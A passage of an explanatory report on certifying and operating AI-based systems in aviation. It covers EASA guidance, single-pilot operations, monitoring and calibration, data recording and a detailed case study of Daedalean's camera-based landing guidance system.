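That is almost eleven times worse than the figure for clear weather, and better training for clear weather would hardly change it. The person and the machine may also rely on the same faulty sensor, or the machine's advice may cause the human error, as when pilots in the diversion trial followed a recommendation to an airport that was filling up. An applicant who multiplies two separately measured rates assumes that none of this happens.

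### The errors that automation has removed

Supporters of automation reply that people also make errors, and that many of the accidents automation prevents go unrecorded. The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002 is a strong example of human error. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while their collision avoidance system was instructing them to climb. They followed the controller, but the crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed their own system's instruction to descend, and 71 people died in the collision. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their systems.

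Overriding a machine can do harm. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of a million landings, and a supervisor catches 70 of those errors but also overrides one in every 10,000 correct outputs. Those overrides add about 100 new errors, so supervision raises the total from 100 to about 130. Supervision is still well worth having if a mistaken override only means flying a second approach, but not if it means ignoring a valid collision warning.

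According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would let a system that clearly makes operations safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This is reasonable in principle, since people also die when a useful warning system is delayed. But the safety benefit is hard to measure, because investigators can count the accidents that automation caused much more easily than the ones it prevented. The applicant supplying the estimate will also have an interest in a high number.

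The record partly supports both sides. In 2013, a working group of the FAA and industry concluded from a review of accidents, incidents and normal flights that automation had made flying safer, but that pilots sometimes relied on it too much. It also found that pilots regularly keep problems, including equipment faults, from getting worse. Those successes rarely appear in accident statistics.

### Fewer pilots at the controls

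Proposals to reduce flight crews raise these questions together. Manufacturers have asked EASA to consider extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps, and single-pilot operations from take-off to landing. Long-haul airlines often carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can rest, and extended minimum-crew operations would let them carry fewer. Manufacturers argue that current automation, with further improvements, new procedures and training, can make up for the missing pilot.

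EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres and the consultancy Deep Blue. It included interviews, a large survey and two experiments. One, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleepiness after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, examined workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and after failures.

Rutten and colleagues describe what happens when the lone pilot needs help. Under present rules, a pilot may take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The new concept would allow rests of 120 to 150 minutes. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no measurable effect of an interrupted rest on crew performance, but it had few participants. Crews did report difficulty working as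 a team again, and in the failure tests most found it hard to keep to the recovery period, especially when the sleeping pilot was the captain.

Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support a handover between pilots, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work.

EASA concluded in 2025 that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. It named five unresolved issues: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleepiness after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. This does not prove that the concept is unsafe, but those who want to change the rule must show that it is as safe, and they have not. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) presents the result as a conclusion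 about single-pilot flying, which the researchers covered in a separate report. Full single-pilot operation would be even harder to justify because there is no second pilot to wake.

Pilot unions welcomed the outcome. The European Cockpit Association told FLYER that the finding "could not be clearer". Its earlier position paper had argued that new technology should raise safety, not merely maintain it, and that safety tends to suffer when economic gain becomes the main goal. Unions have jobs at stake and manufacturers have sales, so neither side's motives show who is right. The unions' strongest point is incapacitation, because vigilance cannot help if the only pilot awake faints. Their case is weaker on errors induced by automation, where the experiments with pairs found little benefit from a second person.

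AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) attributes the pause to opposition from unions such as the US Air Line Pilots Association, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. EASA bases its own explanation on the study, whose result it described as "aligned with expectations". It now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits with two pilots on board before anyone proposes removing one.

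### When Levels 2 and 3 might arrive

Accounts of EASA's timetable conflict. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. The EASA roadmap of May 2023 is less definite:

| Stage | Date in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| First Level 1 approvals | 2025, possibly earlier |
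| First Level 2 and 3A approvals | Around 2035 |
| Gradual introduction of Levels 3A and 3B | Between 2035 and 2050 |
| Full autonomy, beyond the present Level 3 | Probably after 2050 |

Level 3B systems might therefore appear before 2050, and something more advanced from then on. EASA calls the 2035 date a prediction based on industry forecasts and "not a formal target". The dates mainly concern airliners and air traffic management, and EASA expects drone makers to push for full automation sooner.

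The forecast already looks optimistic for cockpits. EASA named no approved airborne system in its September 2026 overview, more than a year after the first Level 1 approvals were due. The roadmap's two examples for 2035 are single-pilot airliners and air traffic control systems that automatically resolve conflicts between aircraft. Single-pilot airliners now have to wait for cockpit technology that manufacturers must first prove with two pilots. The air traffic control systems do not depend on crew size and could arrive first.

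## What must airlines and air traffic providers do once the system is in use?

Airlines and air traffic service providers must do much of the work of showing that an AI-based system remains safe after an authority has approved it. Binding EU rules already require both to manage safety risks and report serious occurrences, whether or not they use AI. EASA's Issue 02 adds objectives on monitoring, warnings and records, but these objectives remain advisory as of December 2026.

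### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

Under objective EXP-05, the system should monitor whether its inputs are inside its operational design domain (ODD). Under EXP-06, it should monitor whether its outputs stay within set performance limits. It should also be able to indicate its confidence in an output (EXP-04) and monitor whether that confidence is high enough (EXP-07).

If a developer has shown that a runway camera works when the sun is at least 5 degrees above the horizon, the aircraft can calculate the sun's angle from its position and the time, then check it with a single comparison. Checking the image itself is much harder because no simple limits on thousands of pixel values separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. EASA suggests using a separate program to detect images unlike the training data. Output checks can use physical limits. If the camera places a truck at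 one end of the runway and, a tenth of a second later, at the other end, at least one position is wrong.

EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range, and no system can check a distribution from one image. Suppose a camera misses 4 per cent of vehicles at dusk and 0.5 per cent at other times. If 5 per cent of the vehicles in the developer's test data appeared at dusk, the overall miss rate would be about 0.7 per cent. For an airline whose aircraft encounter 40 per cent of vehicles at dusk, it would be 1.9 per cent, even if every landing were inside the ODD.

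The right response to a failed check depends on how much the system can still do. If low sun makes a few images unusable, the system may be able to rely briefly on another sensor. In thick fog the camera cannot provide usable images, and EASA expects an alert and a procedure for the crew.

Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 approaches are outside the ODD, and the monitor detects 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Crews would get 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. They would probably soon start ignoring the warnings, so a developer should report how many will be false in normal service, as well as the share of real problems the monitor detects.

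### What "90 per cent confident" should mean

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 outputs marked 90 per cent confident, about 90 should be correct. Chance typically moves that count by about 3 either way, so 87 correct outputs would be unremarkable. If only 70 were correct, the model would be overconfident, and a pilot who took the figure literally would expect 10 errors and get 30.

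EXP-04 calls for a confidence indication based on measurements or on quantified uncertainty, but does not mention calibration. Developers often have to correct a network's raw figures. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern networks were overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by a single number, T, removed much of the problem. For a yes-or-no answer with raw score z, the corrected confidence is

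1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A score of 2.2 gives a confidence of 90 per cent if T is 1, but 75 per cent if T is 2. The developer chooses T so that confidence matches how often the system is right on data kept out of training, and this correction does not change the system's answer.

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in some conditions. For example, a model might mark 1,000 outputs as 90 per cent confident, 900 of them in clear weather and 100 in haze. If 837 of the clear-weather outputs and 63 of the haze outputs are right, the total is 900 and the model looks perfectly calibrated, but it was wrong in haze more than a third of the time. A calibrated model can also be useless. If one runway in 100 has a vehicle on it, a program that always answers "clear, 99 per cent confident" is perfectly calibrated but never detects a vehicle.

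Confidence checks cannot replace ODD checks, because a network may assign very high confidence to an image unlike any in its training data. The developer chose T using familiar images, so the correction may not work for unfamiliar ones.

### What users must learn about the warnings

Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the results of the ODD and confidence checks. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the situation. EASA also expects organisations to adapt their training programmes to AI, and wants managers, instructors and inspectors to receive awareness training.

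Crews using a runway camera most need to learn that the absence of an alert can mean either that the runway is clear or that the camera has stopped checking it. The display should show which is true, and the procedure could be to treat the runway as unchecked whenever the camera is unavailable.

A crew may find a clear instruction more useful than a percentage, but the developer then has to decide when the system should give one. If missing a vehicle is 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary alert, the system should alert whenever the chance of a vehicle exceeds about 0.1 per cent. That threshold makes sense only if the model is well calibrated at such low probabilities. Crews should also know that the designers chose to accept many false alerts, or they may conclude that the camera is faulty.

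### What to record, and for whom

EXP-08 adds the results of these checks to the data that the system should record. EXP-09 asks the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve whatever people need to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user afterwards. EASA distinguishes three purposes:

| Purpose | Who uses the data | What they need to do | Crash-protected memory |
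|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safety in operation | The airline or other organisation using the system | Find deviations and check that safeguards work | Not needed |
| Continuing safety assessment | The company that holds the approval | Detect falling performance and changes in the inputs | Not needed |
| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Reconstruct inputs, outputs and interactions with the user in order | Expected for airborne systems |

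A single recording system may serve all three purposes. It should start automatically, before or when the AI-based system does, and keep recording for as long as that system operates.

An airline would naturally use this data in its flight-data monitoring programme, in which analysts search the records of routine flights for events such as unstable approaches. EU rules require such a programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. Analysts should be able to time each deviation, judge its severity and trace the inputs and outputs that led to it. They could also track what share of the camera's alerts crews dismissed and whether it was rising.

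Under EASA's guidance, the approval holder should decide what counts as a warning sign before the system enters service, by setting metrics, thresholds and review periods. For example, if the developer assumed that 5 per cent of approaches take place at dusk, the holder might investigate whenever the share exceeds 8 per cent over 1,000 approaches. If the assumption were correct, about 50 of those approaches would take place at dusk, give or take 7, so a count above 80 would almost certainly reflect a real change.

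Errors are harder to track than inputs. If the camera and the pilots both miss a truck and nothing happens, nobody will record the error. To find such errors, the approval holder would need people to check a random sample of images, including many that produced no alert.

An investigator with the exact images and the same version of the model can run the network again and test what would have changed its output. Keeping those images takes a lot of storage. A high-definition colour camera taking ten images a second produces about 62 megabytes a second, or 5.6 terabytes over the 25 hours that a flight data recorder covers. Compression would reduce this, but it could alter the pixels enough to change the network's output. Storing exact images only for the last five minutes of an approach would take about 19 gigabytes.

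In airborne systems, the memory should survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power. Investigators could still read the recorders of Air France flight 447 after almost two years on the Atlantic seabed.

### Reporting problems and protecting crews

Recorded data may not show that a system's advice was poor, so airlines also depend on reports from people. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the authority.

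A pilot who rejects a bad recommendation and lands normally may see nothing to report, especially if the system showed no fault. An airline that wants to learn about such cases should explicitly ask pilots to report them. EASA's guidance calls for a broader process for suppliers, users and other outsiders to report possible vulnerabilities, risks or bias.

Under Part 21, the approval holder must collect and investigate reports of failures and defects, and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA finds that a design is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to aircraft operators. For example, a directive might ban use of the runway camera at dusk until the developer has corrected the model.

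People are less likely to report problems if they fear punishment. EU rules therefore require flight-data monitoring to be non-punitive, and protect those who report occurrences except in serious cases such as wilful misconduct. AI could make these protections harder to maintain by creating demand for more personal data. EASA says investigators may need voice recordings or images of what the user did at the workstation to show when cooperation between user and system broke down. An airline could be tempted to use the same recordings to judge individual pilots.

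Data collected for safety can also be used to build commercial products. SafeTeam, for example, trained its tool for predicting unstable approaches on flight-monitoring data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that pilots should receive collective compensation, under a legal agreement, for the continuing value of systems built on their data. Removing names before sharing the data helps protect pilots' identities, but a colleague can often work out who was flying from the date and route.

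### Updating a model

Monitoring will sometimes show that a model needs retraining. EASA's November 2025 proposal excludes learning in service, so the developer would retrain it offline, under change control. An airline that retrained a certified camera's model on data from its own flights would be changing an approved design and would need approval.

A new version of a model needs fresh evidence even if it is better on average. Suppose the old model got 100 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. If the old model also got 50 of those 80 wrong, retraining has introduced 30 new errors. If all 30 are on images of snow ploughs, the update has made the camera worse for an airline that flies mainly to snowy airports.

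How much evidence the developer must replace depends on the change. The table summarises EASA's guidance on reusing an approved model.

| Change | What mostly carries over | What the developer must revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Use at another airport or control centre | Model design and training set-up | ODD limits, data, performance and installation |
| A new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Very little | Nearly everything |
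| New version of the training software | ODD and data | Training, performance and installation |
| New computer on the aircraft | Data and evidence on the trained model | Installation and tests on the new hardware |

In all four cases, the developer must revisit the confidence indication, monitoring and recording. A retrained network may give a confidence of 0.8 where the old one gave 0.9 for equally reliable answers, which would make the old alert threshold wrong for the new version.

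Airlines rarely update a whole fleet at once, so a pilot might fly with the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. The airline needs to tell crews about any difference that affects how they use the system.

### The airline's own tools

Much of the AI that airlines use never goes through aircraft certification. easyJet uses Airbus's Skywise platform to predict component faults, and Alaska Airlines announced in 2021 that its dispatchers would use Flyways, a program that suggests routes for them to accept or reject. EU rules on air operations require European airlines to identify the hazards such tools create, reduce the risks and check that their measures work.

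It is less settled when the tool itself needs qualification. EASA proposed a test in September 2026 under which a tool needs qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it. The test is not binding, and Waller's slides list trustworthy AI tools in a work phase that runs to 2027.

Consider a tool that looks for cracks in photographs of engine blades. One inspection produces 1,000 photographs, and the tool flags 30 of them.

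- **With full verification:** An inspector examines all 1,000 photographs without seeing the tool's results, records any cracks and then compares the two lists. The tool may not need qualification, because the inspection is as thorough as it would be without it. The tool might catch a crack that the inspector missed, but it saves no time.
- **With reliance:** The inspector examines only the 30 flagged photographs, so nobody checks the other 970. If the airline photographs 500 cracked blades a year and the tool misses 2 per cent, ten of them go unnoticed. The tool would need qualification to a standard that reflects what a cracked blade can do to an engine.

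Many airlines will probably want a middle option, in which the inspector looks at all 1,000 photographs with the tool's 30 marks already on them. This check covers every photograph but is not independent, because people tend to look less carefully where a usually reliable aid shows nothing. An airline should treat this as reliance on the tool unless trials show that inspectors find unmarked cracks as often as they did without it.

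EU maintenance rules assume that a person signs for each completed task and releases the aircraft to service. EASA expects Level 1 tools to fit these rules without changes, but an engineer's signature does not prove that they verified the tool's output. A Level 3 system that judged airworthiness by itself would require major changes to the rules.

Predictive maintenance becomes a safety matter mainly when an airline uses it to postpone work. If a tool wrongly predicts that a pump is wearing out, the airline pays for an unnecessary check. But if the airline skips an inspection because the tool wrongly predicts that the pump is healthy, the pump may fail in flight.

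Ordinary software can easily verify some AI outputs. A conventional flight-planning program can recalculate the fuel for a suggested route, and a simple program can compare a roster with the legal limits on duty and rest. Neither program can verify a forecast that a storm will move away, or a prediction that a pilot will be alert after three early starts.

A language-model assistant's answers are easiest to check when they cite a source. An engineer who asks how tight a bolt should be can compare the answer with the current maintenance manual, which EU rules already require engineers to follow. But if the assistant summarises a 40-page procedure, the engineer has to read all 40 pages to find out whether the summary left out a warning. A sensible airline policy would let the assistant find and quote passages for safety-related work, but not replace them with summaries.

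Passenger chatbots create legal risks more than safety risks. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount after travelling, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but an airline would be unwise to expect a different outcome.

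### Assessing a change in air traffic control

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider must assess a change to its equipment, procedures or staff roles before putting it into operation. It must produce a documented argument that the changed service will meet and continue to meet its safety criteria. EASA plans to amend the regulation for AI, but the current version already applies to AI tools.

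Suppose a provider wants to introduce a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb, so that controllers can judge whether one aircraft will pass safely above another. The assessment might go as follows:

1. The provider describes the change, including new procedures, controller training and what happens if the tool fails.
2. It identifies hazards. If the model predicts too fast a climb, two aircraft may come too close.
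3. It sets safety criteria that it can check, such as no increase in late conflict warnings.
4. It analyses the risk and reduces it where necessary, perhaps by adding a margin to each prediction.
5. It verifies the result with recorded traffic, simulations with controllers, and a period in which the tool runs without anyone acting on its output.
6. It decides what to measure in service, such as late warnings per 10,000 flights, and what result would lead it to withdraw the tool.

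Organisations that supply services such as navigation signals but do not control traffic make a narrower assessment. They must show that the changed system will behave as specified, and only as specified, in the stated conditions. For a trained model, the specification would have to include an acceptable error rate.

Evidence from one control centre may not hold at another. Under EASA's guidance, a tool for resolving conflicts may need separate approval for each centre, even within the same provider. The UK Civil Aviation Authority raised a similar concern when it reviewed an assistant for en-route controllers in the SafeTeam project. The assistant did not account for differences in procedures between regions, such as London and Scottish airspace, or for controllers' levels of experience.

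The review also found that the assistant could not detect model drift, a change in accuracy as traffic or procedures change, so its forecasts could become less reliable without anyone noticing. The authority encourages providers to track measures such as controller interventions, the time taken to resolve conflicts and sector overload. However, a fall in interventions could mean either that the tool is working well or that controllers have stopped questioning it.

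Providers can limit the harm from such errors by starting with planning tasks. Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, uses machine learning to predict the routes flights will take, which often differ from their flight plans. Staff use the predictions to forecast how busy each sector will be. A wrong prediction may leave a sector short of staff, but controllers still separate the aircraft themselves.

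According to the SafeTeam review, the controller who made the decision is currently responsible if an AI assistant's advice contributes to an incident. The review found no clear division of responsibility between the developer, the provider and the controller. The provider should settle that division before introducing the tool, because a controller cannot detect drift from a single forecast. The provider can detect it by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened.

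## What does compliance look like for one real system?

Daedalean's Visual Landing System uses a camera and neural networks to guide pilots of small aircraft towards a runway. EASA and the FAA each studied it with the company, and the published reports describe its design, data and errors in unusual detail. None of these studies was an approval, and no certificate for the system has been publicly reported as of December 2026.

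EASA ran two joint projects with Daedalean under innovation partnership contracts, which let the agency learn about a technology early but do not lead to a certificate. EASA published the first report in 2020, with landing guidance as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), first published in 2021, used traffic detection. For the FAA's project, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) described the landing system and its flight tests. Daedalean carried out the work and wrote the report, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

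EASA's Issue 02 concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, then applies the agency's objectives to the system. EASA offers this as a partial illustration, and the paper remains advisory as of December 2026.

### From a camera image to landing guidance

The camera takes six images a second, each of about 12 million pixels. The system handles them in five steps:

1. One neural network looks for runways in the whole image, and ordinary software follows them from image to image.
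2. Once the pilot has selected a runway, the system cuts out the area around it and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. A second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the cut-out, such as the angle between its edges.
4. Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway.
5. A filter smooths the positions, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the planned descent path.

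Step 4 also needs the runway's real width, which comes from a database, because a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one further away. In simplified form, the distance is

d = f × W / w

where W is the real width, w is the width in the image and f is a constant of the camera. If the database gives a width 5 per cent too small, the calculated distance will also be 5 per cent too small, even if the network makes no error.

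### AI Level and criticality

EASA puts the system at Level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting an action or decision. However, EASA's list of the system's functions includes signalling when the pilot should abort a landing. That is hard to distinguish from suggesting an action, so an applicant who kept this function might have to accept Level 1B.

In this example, EASA assumes that the system could contribute to failures up to "hazardous". In an airliner, that severity normally calls for design assurance level B, which EASA's guidance excludes for now. FAA guidance generally accepts the lower level C for a hazardous failure in a small single-engine piston aeroplane like the Cessna 182 that Daedalean used for its tests. A developer could therefore certify the function on a Cessna and still be unable to put the same component in an airliner, unless other equipment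 reduced the harm the component's errors could do.

Balduzzi and colleagues also consider connecting the system to an autopilot for fully autonomous landings, which the flight tests did not include. EASA expects this use to involve more severe failures and a higher AI Level.

### Where the system is meant to work

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
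| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Angle of descent | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5 degrees |
| Pitch and roll | Up to 20 and 30 degrees |
| Light | Daytime, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 kilometres |
| Runway | Hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |
| Image brightness | Between 30 and 140 on the developers' scale |
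| Image contrast | Between 25 and 95 on the developers' scale |

EASA treats most of these as operating conditions of the whole system. Brightness and contrast belong to the operational design domain (ODD) of the AI component, because they depend on the camera.

The limits make the task narrow. At 70 knots, an aircraft flies from 2 miles to 0.3 miles in about 87 seconds, and the guidance ends about 15 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway. The weather must also be good enough for the pilot to see the runway without help.

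### The data and the missing test set

Daedalean collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and generated another 30,000 by computer. Trained staff marked the runway in every real image. At about 20 seconds per image, the marking would have taken about 1,100 hours.

The number of images overstates how varied the data is. A 90-second approach at six images a second produces 540 images, so 200,000 images could come from as few as 370 approaches. Fourteen airports are also a small sample of the world's runways.

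Balduzzi and colleagues therefore tested the second network on several sets of about 2,000 images not used in training. The table shows its errors in locating the near end of the runway after 275 passes through the training data. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network predicted. If the network's uncertainty estimates were accurate and its errors followed a bell curve, this share would be about 68 per cent.

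| Images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within reported deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the same flights as the training data | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

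On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about eleven times as large as on the random images. The network was also overconfident. The 27 per cent share is what we would expect if typical errors were about three times as large as the network estimated. Training runs could last up to 1,000 passes, so a later version may have done better. But Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised some features of its training runways and needed further development.

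These are also validation results. The project had no separate test set because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. Issue 02 nevertheless describes the developer recording the model's performance on a test set. That makes sense as an account of what an applicant would do, but the FAA project provides no such result.

### What happened in flight

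On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated the system in Florida on two flights, with 18 approaches and a final landing after each flight. Two FAA staff were invited on board to observe, and a pilot from the avionics manufacturer Avidyne flew the aircraft.

On the first approach, to a runway used in training, the guidance began at 1.9 miles and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path measured by GPS. When the pilot made sharp turns on two later approaches, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The test computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds.

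The system gave guidance on five of seven approaches to two runways at Vero Beach that were not in the network's training data. On the other two approaches, it detected several runways, including a parallel one, and could not identify the right one. It reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance, which was the safe response. It also briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway while cruising between airports.

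The second flight continued past sunset. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system still gave useful guidance when the runway was barely visible. The network performed well, but the sun was already below the system's 5-degree limit, so a finished product should have withheld its guidance. The system did not engage on the final landing in the dark. FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it.

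Even 18 perfect approaches would have shown only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about 15 per cent of approaches in similar conditions. The flights were useful for finding faults but far too few to support a failure rate for certification.

### What engineers and pilots are told

To explain the network to engineers, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of an image one at a time and measured how much the calculated position changed. The network relied mostly on the runway's corners and edges and on the horizon. In a second test, they blurred either the runway or everything around it. Blurring the runway usually made the calculated position much worse than blurring the surroundings did, as it should.

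This method is more convincing than a saliency map that merely looks right, because it measures changes in the output. One exception was Buochs, where the surroundings became more important as the aircraft got closer, and the researchers marked several periods of the test approaches for further examination. An authority would want to know whether the network was using something found only at Buochs.

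As an explanation, the pilot sees an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected outline drawn over it. EASA considers this a powerful explanation because accurately placed corners imply accurate guidance. A pilot can compare the outline with the runway without knowing anything about neural networks.

However, Balduzzi and colleagues add the condition that the runway data must be correct, which EASA's summary omits. In one test approach, the database width for a Vero Beach runway was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated both distance and height. If an aircraft were 2,000 metres from the runway and 105 metres above it, a width 5 per cent too small would lead the system to estimate 1,900 metres and about 100 metres. The descent angle would still be 3 degrees and the outline would still fit the runway perfectly, so the pilot would see nothing wrong.

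An outline can also look right without being accurate enough. Small errors in the corners can cause large errors in height, and from far away the runway's edges appear almost parallel, which makes the calculation more sensitive. Nobody tested how large an error pilots would notice, or whether they would have time to look. The FAA project excluded display design, although the FAA observers could note human-factors concerns.

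EASA also cites the system's uncertainty estimate as evidence for EXP-17, the objective on valid explanations. The poor results on unfamiliar runways weaken that evidence.

### What was checked, and by whom

Daedalean separated the people who labelled images from those who developed the network. The developers inspected a random sample from each batch of labels and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it. Some errors still got through. When the researchers examined the network's worst results, they found a case in which the network was right and the label was wrong.

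Every file in the process, from camera images to the trained network, carries its own checksum and those of the files it came from, so an auditor could trace a network back to its images. The company used MD5, which catches accidental damage but offers weak protection against deliberate tampering, because researchers have known for years how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum. A real applicant should use a stronger method.

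The installed system was further from certification than the network. Daedalean ran it on a commercial graphics processor, using experimental software not developed to the airborne standard DO-178C. In a separate study, EASA and Daedalean examined whether such processors could meet the agency's hardware guidance and identified several challenges. They kept that analysis confidential until January 2024, according to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024).

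Daedalean's engineers produced nearly all of this evidence. FAA staff observed the flights, but the report describes no independent FAA test of the network and no formal finding that the system complied with a regulation. In a certification project, the authority could have demanded a test set, rejected the results or required more flights.

### What the pilot can override

As a Level 1A system, it controls nothing. The pilot chooses the runway, flies the aircraft, decides whether to land and can ignore the guidance at any time. In good visibility, the pilot can land without the system by looking through the windscreen, which is a strong safeguard.

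EASA considers that the system could fully meet the objectives on learning assurance and explainability, so the example adds no further layer of protection. That assessment seems optimistic given the missing test set and the errors on unfamiliar runways. The studies also did not test whether pilots would reject wrong guidance.

If the guidance were connected to an autopilot, any pilot would need a way to take over and enough time to do it. The guidance would still end about 15 seconds before the aircraft reached the runway, and Balduzzi and colleagues leave the rest of the landing to another system or a later extension.

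### What the system monitors and records

The design includes two kinds of check on whether the network is working within its limits. Ordinary software compares the aircraft's approximate position and the image's brightness and contrast with set ranges. The second check uses disagreement between networks. The "second network" described above is in fact four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The system averages their answers, and calculates its uncertainty as

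total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ)²

Here μₘ is the answer from network m, σₘ is the standard deviation that network m outputs, and μ is the average answer. Suppose the four networks estimate an angle as 40, 40, 41 and 43 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The average is 41 degrees, the first term is 1 and the second is 1.5, so the total variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6 degrees. If the uncertainty is too high, the system withholds its guidance.

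This check can fail because the four networks learned from the same images. They may all make the same mistake on an unusual runway and therefore agree. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about such common failures. They also had to switch off the detection of unfamiliar images during the flight tests because it was unfinished, so the flights provide little evidence of how well it works.

The system's dependence on GPS is another problem. One purpose of the project was to see whether the camera could serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone interferes with it. But the position check needs an approximate position from another source, such as GPS, and the test system used GPS to help select the runway. If the GPS position is false, the check could reject good guidance or approve guidance outside the system's limits. An applicant would have to show that the backup still works without GPS.

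During the tests, the aircraft recorded the camera images, the system's outputs and GPS data for comparison. EASA suggests that where storage is limited, an operator could record only the outputs, or only cases of high uncertainty or disagreement with other sensors. That would help monitor performance, but an investigator could not rerun the network from its outputs alone. An operator could instead record the small cut-out images, which take up only about 27 megabytes uncompressed for a 90-second approach. These would be enough to rerun the second network, though not the first.

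### An easier case: predicting climbs and descents

Issue 02 also contains a use case from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. A neural network estimates how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and Eurocontrol's systems use the estimates in the trajectories they already calculate. The user sees a familiar trajectory that should be more accurate. Users need little new explanation because neither their task nor their display changes much.

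A wrong estimate can still matter. An aircraft climbing from 10,000 to 35,000 feet takes 12.5 minutes at 2,000 feet a minute, but almost 17 minutes at 1,500. If it flies 7 nautical miles a minute, the slower climb means it reaches cruising height about 29 nautical miles later. A pilot can compare a runway outline with the runway, but a wrong trajectory would look as plausible as the right one.

The provider can measure the network's errors on thousands of flights without asking users to spot them, because radar soon shows how fast each aircraft actually climbed. For this system, work on monitoring would probably improve safety more than work on explanations.

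### What became of the system and the company

Daedalean described the FAA project on its website as "important pre-work" for certifying neural networks in the United States. There is no public sign that any authority has since certified the landing system.

The company got further with PilotEye, its camera-based traffic detector for small aircraft. Its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, and asked EASA to validate it at the same time (Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*). Unlike the landing studies, this was a formal application for approval.

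Approval has taken longer than planned. Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the company's target date at risk, and a later target of early 2025 also passed. Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri in 2025 that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities. An authority still has to find that the finished product complies. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, September 2026) includes PilotEye among the AI products coming to small aircraft, but no public source reports a certificate for it.

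Destinus, a maker of uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers, completed its purchase of Daedalean by January 2026 for about $225 million, Aerospace Testing International reported. Destinus says civil work will continue, but it also plans to use Daedalean's technology in interceptors and cruise missiles, and it made Gouverneur head of its military programmes.

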